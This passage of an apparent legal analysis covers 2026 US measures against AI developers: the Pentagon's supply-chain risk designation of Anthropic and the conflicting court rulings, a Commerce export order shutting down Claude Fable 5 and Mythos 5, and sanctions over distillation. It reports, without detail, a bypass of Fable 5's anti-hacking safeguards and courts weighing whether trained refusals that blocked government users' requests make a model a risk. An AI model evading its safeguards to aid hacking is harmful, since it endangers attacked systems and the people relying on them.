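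Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company is not trying to force the Pentagon to do business with it. According to the brief, officials could choose another supplier by ordinary means, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. The brief objects to the use of a law against saboteurs to punish an American company for its public statements and negotiating positions.

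### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Her injunction still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the company's public criticism had been a substantial reason for the government's actions. The memo was direct evidence of this, because Michael had written in it that the risk grew as Anthropic used the talks for "public relations" and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

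Under the test Lin applied, the government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. She held that it had not proved this. No one at the Pentagon had called the two limits a security risk in the two years they had been in place. The government's theory about hidden limits also implied that it would have distrusted Anthropic even if Amodei had signed.

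Lin thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the DPA, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security. On March 4, after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, several agencies began working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. The government could fairly say that a product may be valuable even if its supplier is unreliable, but Michael's email is hard to reconcile with his memo of two days earlier.

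She also found that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under section 3252, that the record contained no explanation of which milder measures the Pentagon had considered, and that the government should have given the company a hearing first. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and some claims against agencies that had taken little or no action.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

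In the case over the 2018 act, three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, MeriTalk reported. They acknowledged, according to the law firm Jones Walker, that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", and asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

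At the May 19 hearing, two of the judges seemed to think the nature of the technology was reason enough for concern. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Gregory Katsas as saying "the model is still unpredictable" and Neomi Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box".

On September 25, Judges Katsas and Rao of the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would perform as they needed.

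Anthropic had argued that a supply-chain risk requires hostile intent. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, Katsas answered for the majority by giving "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning, roughly to operate or control skillfully. Under that meaning, what Anthropic does to its model counts regardless of its reasons.

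The majority also rejected the First Amendment claim, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it a large contract. Talks continued after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 urging limits on AI weapons. Officials acted only when he rejected the clause. Katsas disapproved of the language of Hegseth's February 27 post but read the post as a complaint about a contract. On due process, he held that the Pentagon had promptly notified Anthropic of the exclusion and then given it a fair chance to respond. The 2018 act allows officials to delay notice in urgent cases.

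Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that Congress wrote the 2018 act to target "nefarious actors" who use deception. She therefore did not need to decide the speech claim. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable is a risk.

The majority is more persuasive on "any person", since Congress had used "adversary" in the older law and chose a wider term in 2018. But Henderson's reading fits the rest of the definition better. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and readers usually take a general word in that position to cover similar acts. If it covers every way of controlling a product, then any developer that trains its model to refuse some requests is a supply-chain risk whenever the Pentagon wants those requests answered.

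### Why the courts disagreed

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an adversary, while the D.C. Circuit needed to find only that a person might manipulate a product. Both courts could be right about their own statutes. But they also disagreed about the First Amendment and due process, which applied in both cases.

Lin and the D.C. Circuit's majority had much the same facts about the refused requests and the military operation, but they differed over how much evidence a security judgment needs. Lin accepted that judges should defer to the government on national security, but she looked for proof behind each statement in Michael's memo and found little. The majority said that national security assessments call for "more deference" and treated the officials' uncertainty as a sufficient reason to act.

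The burden of proof mattered more for the speech claim. In California, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted anyway, whereas in Washington, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a refusal to sign and a public criticism, so the timing could support either side, and whichever side had the burden of proof was likely to lose.

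Lin was also judging a much broader set of measures. A ban covering every federal agency and every contractor's private dealings looks more like punishment than one department's decision about what to buy does.

IEEPA does not require challenges to go to a single appeals court, so a developer fighting an order under it could usually start in a trial court near its headquarters, as WeChat's users did. Anthropic lacked this advantage in Washington because the 2018 act sends all challenges to one appeals court. The developer would still face judges who hesitate to question security claims, and the government could easily claim, usually correctly, that a model is unpredictable.

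### Contractors and the rehearing request

Hegseth's announcement affected Anthropic's business well beyond the military. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

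Government lawyers soon described the section 3252 designation in much narrower terms than Hegseth had. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a post by the law firm Wiley, they told Lin's court that contractors could go on using Claude for other work, and could even use it under a general license to write software for a military system. Many customers had reacted before hearing this. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

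On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant.

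The court had not acted on the petition by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive. The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction is in the Ninth Circuit, where both sides had agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's business with most other agencies.

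## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter restricting two of its newest models. Anthropic now needed a license before any foreigner, anywhere, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. It could not tell which users were foreigners, so it shut both models down for everyone. The United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

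Trump did not declare an emergency, and Lutnick relied on ECRA, the permanent export control statute. The letter still worked like an emergency order because it took effect immediately, needed no approval from outside the executive branch and applied "until further notice". It even required fewer formal steps than an order under IEEPA, for which a president has to declare an emergency, publish the order and give Congress the reasons. Commerce lifted the requirement after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it.

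### The voluntary review of June 2

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and officials consulted the company while working out a response. The result was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2. The order directs the director of the National Security Agency to decide, using classified tests, which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies had until August 1 to work out the details.

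Officials first planned a 90-day review but shortened it to reassure the industry, according to press reports cited in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that major developers could decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That limit applies only to the section's own authority. A later clause preserves the powers that other laws give agencies, so Commerce could still do anything ECRA allowed. The letter to Anthropic therefore did not violate the order, although a developer who read the order on June 2 would have had little reason to expect the letter on June 12.

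### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against hacking and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organizations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the report reached the government. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

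News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's report on the letter, which Bloomberg had obtained. Anthropic had to apply for an individual license before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any "foreign person" wherever located. Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The requirement therefore covered many of Anthropic's own researchers, as well as, for example, a French engineer in San Francisco on a work visa. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

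Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Every request from a foreign user might have been a separate violation, and the government can impose civil export penalties without proving fault. The company therefore had a much stronger reason to cut off all users than GitHub had to remove the Tornado Cash code. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but few online services record their customers' citizenship. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect this information, so a similar future order might not have to cut off Americans.

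The shutdown also cut off allies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was evaluating the two models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### Two accounts of the danger

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), reports both sides' accounts of the bypass. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, publicly defended the order, saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that a company trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable 5. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused, and the administration turned to export controls as a last resort.

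Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and its results minor, and said that other public models could produce the same results without a bypass. The company also argued that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect, and that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, the industry would have to stop releasing new models.

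Anthropic's view did not change after two weeks of further testing. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, matched what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners gave little protection against this misuse. Anthropic still trained a new filter that stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

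The government published no evidence. Anthropic did, but it had run the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates models, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named the same center as the office that does such work, S&P Global (2026) reported. Both statements can be true, because even the strongest safeguards in the industry may leave a gap that officials consider intolerable if they fear what the model could do without safeguards.

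The official who spoke to Axios said instead that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. A short delay makes more sense under that explanation than under Sacks's, because it would give defenders time to repair their systems. But Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick, announcing on X that the controls had ended, gave another reason, that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

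### How the restriction ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and the talks soon became daily. On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions, including what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted and who would decide. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) asked for answers by June 26.

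On that date Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which let the company provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the list had more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to revisit the license requirement "should circumstances change", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

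A third letter, on June 30, ended the requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

The second letter said that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but gave no details. Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer, and includes giving officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. The company also promised to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses of the safeguards, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. It had done some of this for almost two years, and it may have been willing to do the rest anyway. But it made the promises while the government was keeping two of its products off the market, and neither Congress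 nor the public helped set the terms.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which directs Commerce to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The statute (GovInfo) lets Commerce use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress thus expressly approved is-informed letters for this purpose.

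But the same sentence confines these controls to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, in the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the president leads a process in which the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments identify such technologies. They must consider whether a control would work and how it would affect American development, and must give the public a chance to comment. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been out for only three days, so nobody had commented on them. Commerce would need to show that the government had already identified a broader category that included them.

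The four House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed this process and, if not, what authority it had to skip the process. Kessler told the House committee in July that BIS does not necessarily consult other departments before sending an is-informed letter. That may well be true of such letters in general, but it does not answer the question about section 4817, which makes identification a condition of the control.

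The other ground, section 744.22 of the EAR, has no such condition. It concerns military intelligence agencies in China, Russia, Venezuela and some other countries. BIS may tell a company individually that "specific exports" need a license because of an unacceptable risk that such an agency will obtain or use them. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for finding such a risk.

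They found no precedent for its breadth, however. The letter covered every foreign person, including British officials and Canadian programmers. Commerce could answer that a Russian intelligence officer can open an account from London under a false name, so a ban limited to a few countries could be evaded. But this argument applies to anything sold online, so accepting it would let BIS use a rule about the spies of particular countries to restrict any such product worldwide.

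Is-informed letters normally name particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce has used them mostly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step toward a public rule. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could issue such a rule here by identifying which technical features of a model concern it and publishing a control that applies to every developer.

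Anthropic might also have claimed that the models were exempt as published software, which the EAR do not cover. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument plausible because the models were so widely available. But the exemption exists for things that anyone can already get, and the millions of people who could send questions to Fable 5 could not obtain a copy of it.

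### Whether using a model is an export

Even if the two models were controlled technology, Commerce could require a license only for exporting or transferring them. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control, and the law treats each differently.

A model's weights fit the export rules most easily. Sending them to Germany would be an export, and giving them to a German employee in California would be a deemed export. But Fable 5's weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would affect only the company's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

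The model's answers are a second possibility. The EAR define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another controlled item, and certain hacking tools are controlled items. An answer that explained how to build one might therefore count as technology, and giving it to a foreign customer would then be an export. This theory would justify requiring a license for dangerous answers much better than for recipes and essays. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that Lutnick's letter did not mention answers. The letter named the two models but did not say which controlled items they might help someone build.

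In practice, the letter stopped access to the running model, and that restriction conflicts with Commerce's own rules. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. When BIS revised the definition in 2016, it explained that a theoretical chance to obtain technology is not a release. A customer of Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the weights, source code or design. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release.

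Commerce could reply that access gives away the model itself, because a rival can copy its abilities by distillation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But the EAR already deal with a similar risk in ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule covers only source code. If the possibility of slow and difficult extraction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make a model's answers one.

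BIS had also taken the opposite position in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, telling companies that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies built their businesses on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. An agency may change its position, but judges tend to be skeptical when it does so in a private letter to one company without acknowledging the change.

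Congress seems to have shared BIS's earlier view. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend ECRA to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown reads it as a judgment that BIS needed new authority. The bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, because only one chamber has passed it and legislators sometimes write bills to remove doubt about a power they think an agency already has. But together with the advisory opinions, it would have been awkward for the government in court.

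The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would not have helped either, because it did not restrict API access. BIS's November 2026 rule against remote use of chips restricts exports of the chips themselves, so it does not depend on the theory that access is an export.

Rozenshtein and the *Harvard Law Review* essay were closer on the legal basis for the June letter than their wording suggests. Rozenshtein called it "plausible" and the essay called it "novel and uncertain", but Rozenshtein was writing on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and already doubted that remote use of a model was an export. A court would probably have let Commerce control the weights and foreign employees' access to them. Commerce would have had much more trouble defending the ban on use by ordinary customers, who were nearly all of the people affected.

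### Whether IEEPA would have served better

The president could have avoided the argument over exports by issuing a similar order under IEEPA, which covers contracts in which a foreigner has an interest. A foreign customer's subscription is plainly such a contract, and OFAC's sanctions on Russia already forbid certain cloud-based services. IEEPA would also have applied to the French engineer in San Francisco without any theory of deemed exports.

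| | The ECRA letter of June 12 | An order under IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | Not needed | Needed, and renewed every year |
| Publication | Private letter | Published order, with a report to Congress |
| Foreign customers' access | Covered only if access is an export | Covered as a transaction |
| Information | Published material exempt | "Informational materials" exempt |
| Order to a single company | Is-informed letter | No close equivalent at OFAC |

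The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls IEEPA an "even shakier" basis. It finds that the emergency declared in May 2019 over foreign technology in American networks, which Trump used against TikTok, is a poor fit because it concerns imports. The 2015 emergency over malicious hacking, which already supported the 2021 order on cloud customers, looks more suitable. Trump could have issued a new order the same afternoon extending it to dangerous AI models.

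The larger obstacle is the Berman Amendment, which protects informational materials from orders under IEEPA. Legion LegalTech, a customer that sued over the June order, argued that Fable 5 and its answers are such materials because most of what a customer receives is text. The amendment does not require a human author, and a report on Brazilian tax law is useful in the same way whether a consultant or a model wrote it.

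In reply, the government could cite the Treasury rule excluding material that doesn't yet exist when the parties make their deal, since a model's answers never exist in advance. It could also argue that each answer is made for a single customer, whereas Judge Beetlestone protected TikTok's videos partly because their makers meant them for a wide audience.

The government could also argue that it was regulating a tool. People use frontier models to write programs, run them and correct the results, which is closer to hiring an engineer than to buying a book. That comparison fits some uses of Fable 5 much better than others. A court might decide that a customer who asks the model to explain a poem receives information, while one who has it work through a company's software receives a service. An order barring all use by foreigners would then be partly unlawful, and one limited to hacking would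 be much safer legally.

Two earlier rulings suggest how the government might draft such an order. Judge Nichols would have allowed a measure that affects information only incidentally, so officials could justify the order solely as a defense against cyberattacks. Under Judge Patel's reading in the encryption case, the amendment stops protecting material once Commerce controls its export for national security reasons. Lutnick's letter, if valid, might have imposed such a control. Neither ruling binds other courts.

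IEEPA would thus have given Trump firmer authority over foreign customers but also given challengers a better argument about speech. It was probably the stronger law for a ban on a few hostile countries, supported by evidence of hacking, but neither statute was a very secure basis for a worldwide ban on every use of a model. The public would have learned more from an IEEPA order, since Trump would have had to name the threat and explain it to Congress. Americans learned of the June letter from Anthropic's announcement and could read its text because someone gave Bloomberg a copy.

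### Why no court ruled

Anthropic had sued the Pentagon within a week of its formal designation, but it did not sue Commerce. HSF Kramer's lawyers describe this as a choice to cooperate, and the company had practical reasons for it. It had confidentially filed to go public when its valuation exceeded $900 billion, and investors dislike an open-ended fight with a regulator. Lutnick could end the restriction with one letter. A lawsuit might have ended the talks, and it probably would not have been faster. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic got its first injunction 17 days after filing suit, while Commerce lifted the export controls in 18 days.

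Legion took no part in those talks. The San Jose company makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, and it had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Its programmers included Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asking the judge to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) summarizes Legion's claims that the order exceeded the authority granted by ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions.

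Each of Legion's claims was difficult to win. ECRA exempts most BIS actions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so Legion could not count on the usual arguments that an agency had failed to explain its decision or seek public comment. IEEPA's limits, including the Berman Amendment, apply to orders issued under IEEPA, which Lutnick had not invoked. Legion's strongest claim was that access to a model is not an export and that Commerce had therefore exceeded its authority under ECRA. Judges can consider such a claim even when Congress has barred ordinary review, but they usually require a clear violation.

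The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers said the suit was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Legion might have tried to continue the case. Courts sometimes let a case proceed when the government voluntarily stops the disputed conduct but remains free to resume it. The Tornado Cash plaintiffs won a permanent order after OFAC had delisted the program. But a small company that has its models back has little reason to pay for more litigation.

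Commerce therefore lifted the restriction without abandoning the legal theory behind it, and no judge has rejected that theory. The same could easily happen again, because the developer that receives such a letter has the most at stake and the best lawyers, but also the most to gain from settling quickly. Once it settles, its customers no longer have a reason to sue. HSF Kramer advises other businesses to consider negotiating first, based on Anthropic's experience. That is sound advice for a single company, but if every company follows it, the courts may never decide what ECRA allows.

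### GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI offered its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. It said it had shown the government its plans before the launch and was limiting the release at the government's request. OpenAI described the limited release as a "short-term step", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" for users who had expected an open launch.

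No one has reported that OpenAI received an is-informed letter or any other legal order. Semafor wrote that the government had approved the partners, while OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their names with the government. OpenAI held back a finished product for 12 days because officials asked it to, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad release.

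No one can know what OpenAI would have done if Commerce had not acted against Anthropic. OpenAI was already taking part in government reviews and had told officials that it could not keep working that way for long. But it made its decision two weeks after Anthropic had refused a similar request, while Anthropic's model was off the market.

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward under a voluntary scheme. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that any laboratory tempted to skip the review set out in the June order now understands that BIS can restrict its models.

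### Is it licensing?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now controls which frontier models reach the public and when. In his view, no single measure created this control, but a voluntary review becomes compulsory once everyone has seen what happens to a company that refuses. He worries most about favoritism. Officials could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while a better-connected rival releases its own.

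Conner has no evidence that this has happened, and accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the fear of unequal treatment has some basis. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was still defending the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, publicly celebrated the export order.

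The complaint about licensing also came from outside the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right technology think tank, treats the handling of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation of its author's earlier prediction that the June 2 order would amount to involuntary licensing. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

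The Just Security essay on the "Chokepoint State", a response to the June 2 order, uses the term for a way of governing in which officials control access to essential points in the economy and use that control to reward allies and punish opponents. It argues that the large laboratories may welcome such an arrangement. The order lets them help design the review and choose the trusted partners, and it leaves smaller rivals outside. It also sets no limit on how long "early" access lasts, so a model might stay with the government and a few favored companies indefinitely.

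Later events have supported only part of this account. Officials did write the rules in private, as the essay predicted. But Fable 5 returned to the public after 18 days, GPT-5.6 followed soon after, and neither company seemed to welcome the arrangement. The essay also confidently predicted that courts would immediately stop a compulsory permit system that had no plausible basis in a statute. Lutnick cited a statute ten days after the order, and the restriction ended before a judge could decide whether that statute provided a plausible basis.

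The administration reasonably denies that it licenses models. No rule requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, and Anthropic released Fable 5 after declining to pause. Officials acted on a specific report about a specific model, negotiated with its maker and withdrew the restriction within weeks. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, cited that speed as proof that the department could protect security without sacrificing America's lead in AI. A general licensing law would burden every developer, including those whose models raise no concerns, and its technical thresholds might be out of date within a year. Kessler told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security.

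"Licensing" is therefore the wrong word for the law, though it comes close to describing what OpenAI did in June, when the company waited for officials to agree before it sold a finished product. Developers can refuse such a request from officials only by risking an order like the one Anthropic received. Under a licensing law, an applicant could find out what it had to prove, how long the decision would take and where to appeal. Anthropic had none of that information on June 12. Only days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with outside assessment and protection against political favoritism. Members of Congress have since introduced bills to create such a power.

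The answer also matters to foreign customers. Semafor found European officials frustrated at their dependence on decisions in Washington. William Reinsch, who once ran the government's export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls push buyers toward other suppliers, as happened earlier with satellites, night-vision equipment and encryption. He considers overly loose controls equally dangerous because they let American technology leak to China and Russia. Eighteen days was probably too short to make many customers switch, but a business choosing a model for the next several years now has to consider that it could suddenly lose access to an American one.

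The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August, as the June 2 order required, but did not publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what it contained. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in mid-October that the framework was still secret. Outsiders did not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether a participating developer may still share an unreleased model with a foreign government such as Britain's, whose testers lost access in June.

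## Sanctions against Chinese AI developers

After Commerce's June letter kept foreigners from accessing two American models, the administration turned in July to Chinese models that Americans were already using. Officials accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of copying Claude Fable 5 and threatened sanctions, but had apparently not imposed them by early December. They did sanction a Chinese start-up and its investors over an older theft from Google, and they made it harder for Chinese developers to rent American chips abroad.

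### The case against Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights that performed close to the best American models. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale and obtained restricted Nvidia chips outside China. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios offered no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into Kimi K3, and that AI researchers disagreed over whether the dates allowed it.

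Before Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic had sold Fable 5 for only about 18 days, from June 9 to 12 and again from July 1. Training a model of K3's size takes months, so Fable 5 cannot have shaped most of it. But developers finish a model by refining it on a much smaller set of examples, and Moonshot could have collected those in two weeks. Anthropic might be able to tell from its records that someone had harvested answers in bulk, but not what Moonshot then did with them.

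The day before Kratsios spoke, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine Chinese open-weight models for stolen technology. "We have the ability to sanction them because of this theft," he said, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Axios had just reported that the White House was considering a complete ban on Chinese open models, but officials distanced themselves from the report.

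China's commerce ministry replied on July 27, calling the accusations baseless and accusing Washington of "AI hegemony", according to *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. The ministry pointed out that Chinese models had come out at around the same time as leading American ones, and said that many American companies distilled Chinese models themselves. The first point somewhat weakens the specific claim about Fable 5. The second does not answer the charge, although, if true, it would make it harder to present distillation as a uniquely Chinese form of theft. The ministry also promised "all necessary measures" if the United States acted.

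Better evidence that distillation matters to Chinese developers came in November. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month, but the release was delayed. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter, who said that improved American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If that is right, technical defenses at American laboratories slowed a Chinese rival while the government was still only threatening to do so.

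### Which developers the government has restricted

The United States had already restricted Chinese companies that build language models when SiliconANGLE wrote in July that sanctions would be the first measure aimed directly at Chinese model makers, so that description is true only in a narrow sense. In October 2019 Commerce put SenseTime, a facial-recognition company that now also builds language models, on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive goods, software or technology covered by the EAR. In December 2021 the Treasury used an IEEPA emergency over Chinese military and surveillance companies to bar Americans from buying SenseTime's shares. Commerce added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, saying that its research helped China's military.

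None of these measures froze a developer's property or concerned distillation. OFAC appears never to have imposed full blocking sanctions on a major Chinese model developer.

Z.ai's case suggests that the Entity List does little to limit the spread of open models. The list restricts what others may supply to a company, but it doesn't prevent the company from releasing its models. Nearly two years after its listing, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three times its size. The listing presumably made Z.ai's work slower and more expensive, but it did not stop Americans from using its models.

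### Ding, Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities for their links to Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of Google's confidential AI files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In 2023 he founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

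According to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), the State Department gave a separate reason for each target. It found that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in the theft or benefited from it. MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm that runs a start-up program, had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The other three targets were two funds that MiraclePlus manages and an entity owned by one of them. Zhisuan promoted software to speed up machine learning, so even the start-up at the center of the case did not develop frontier models.

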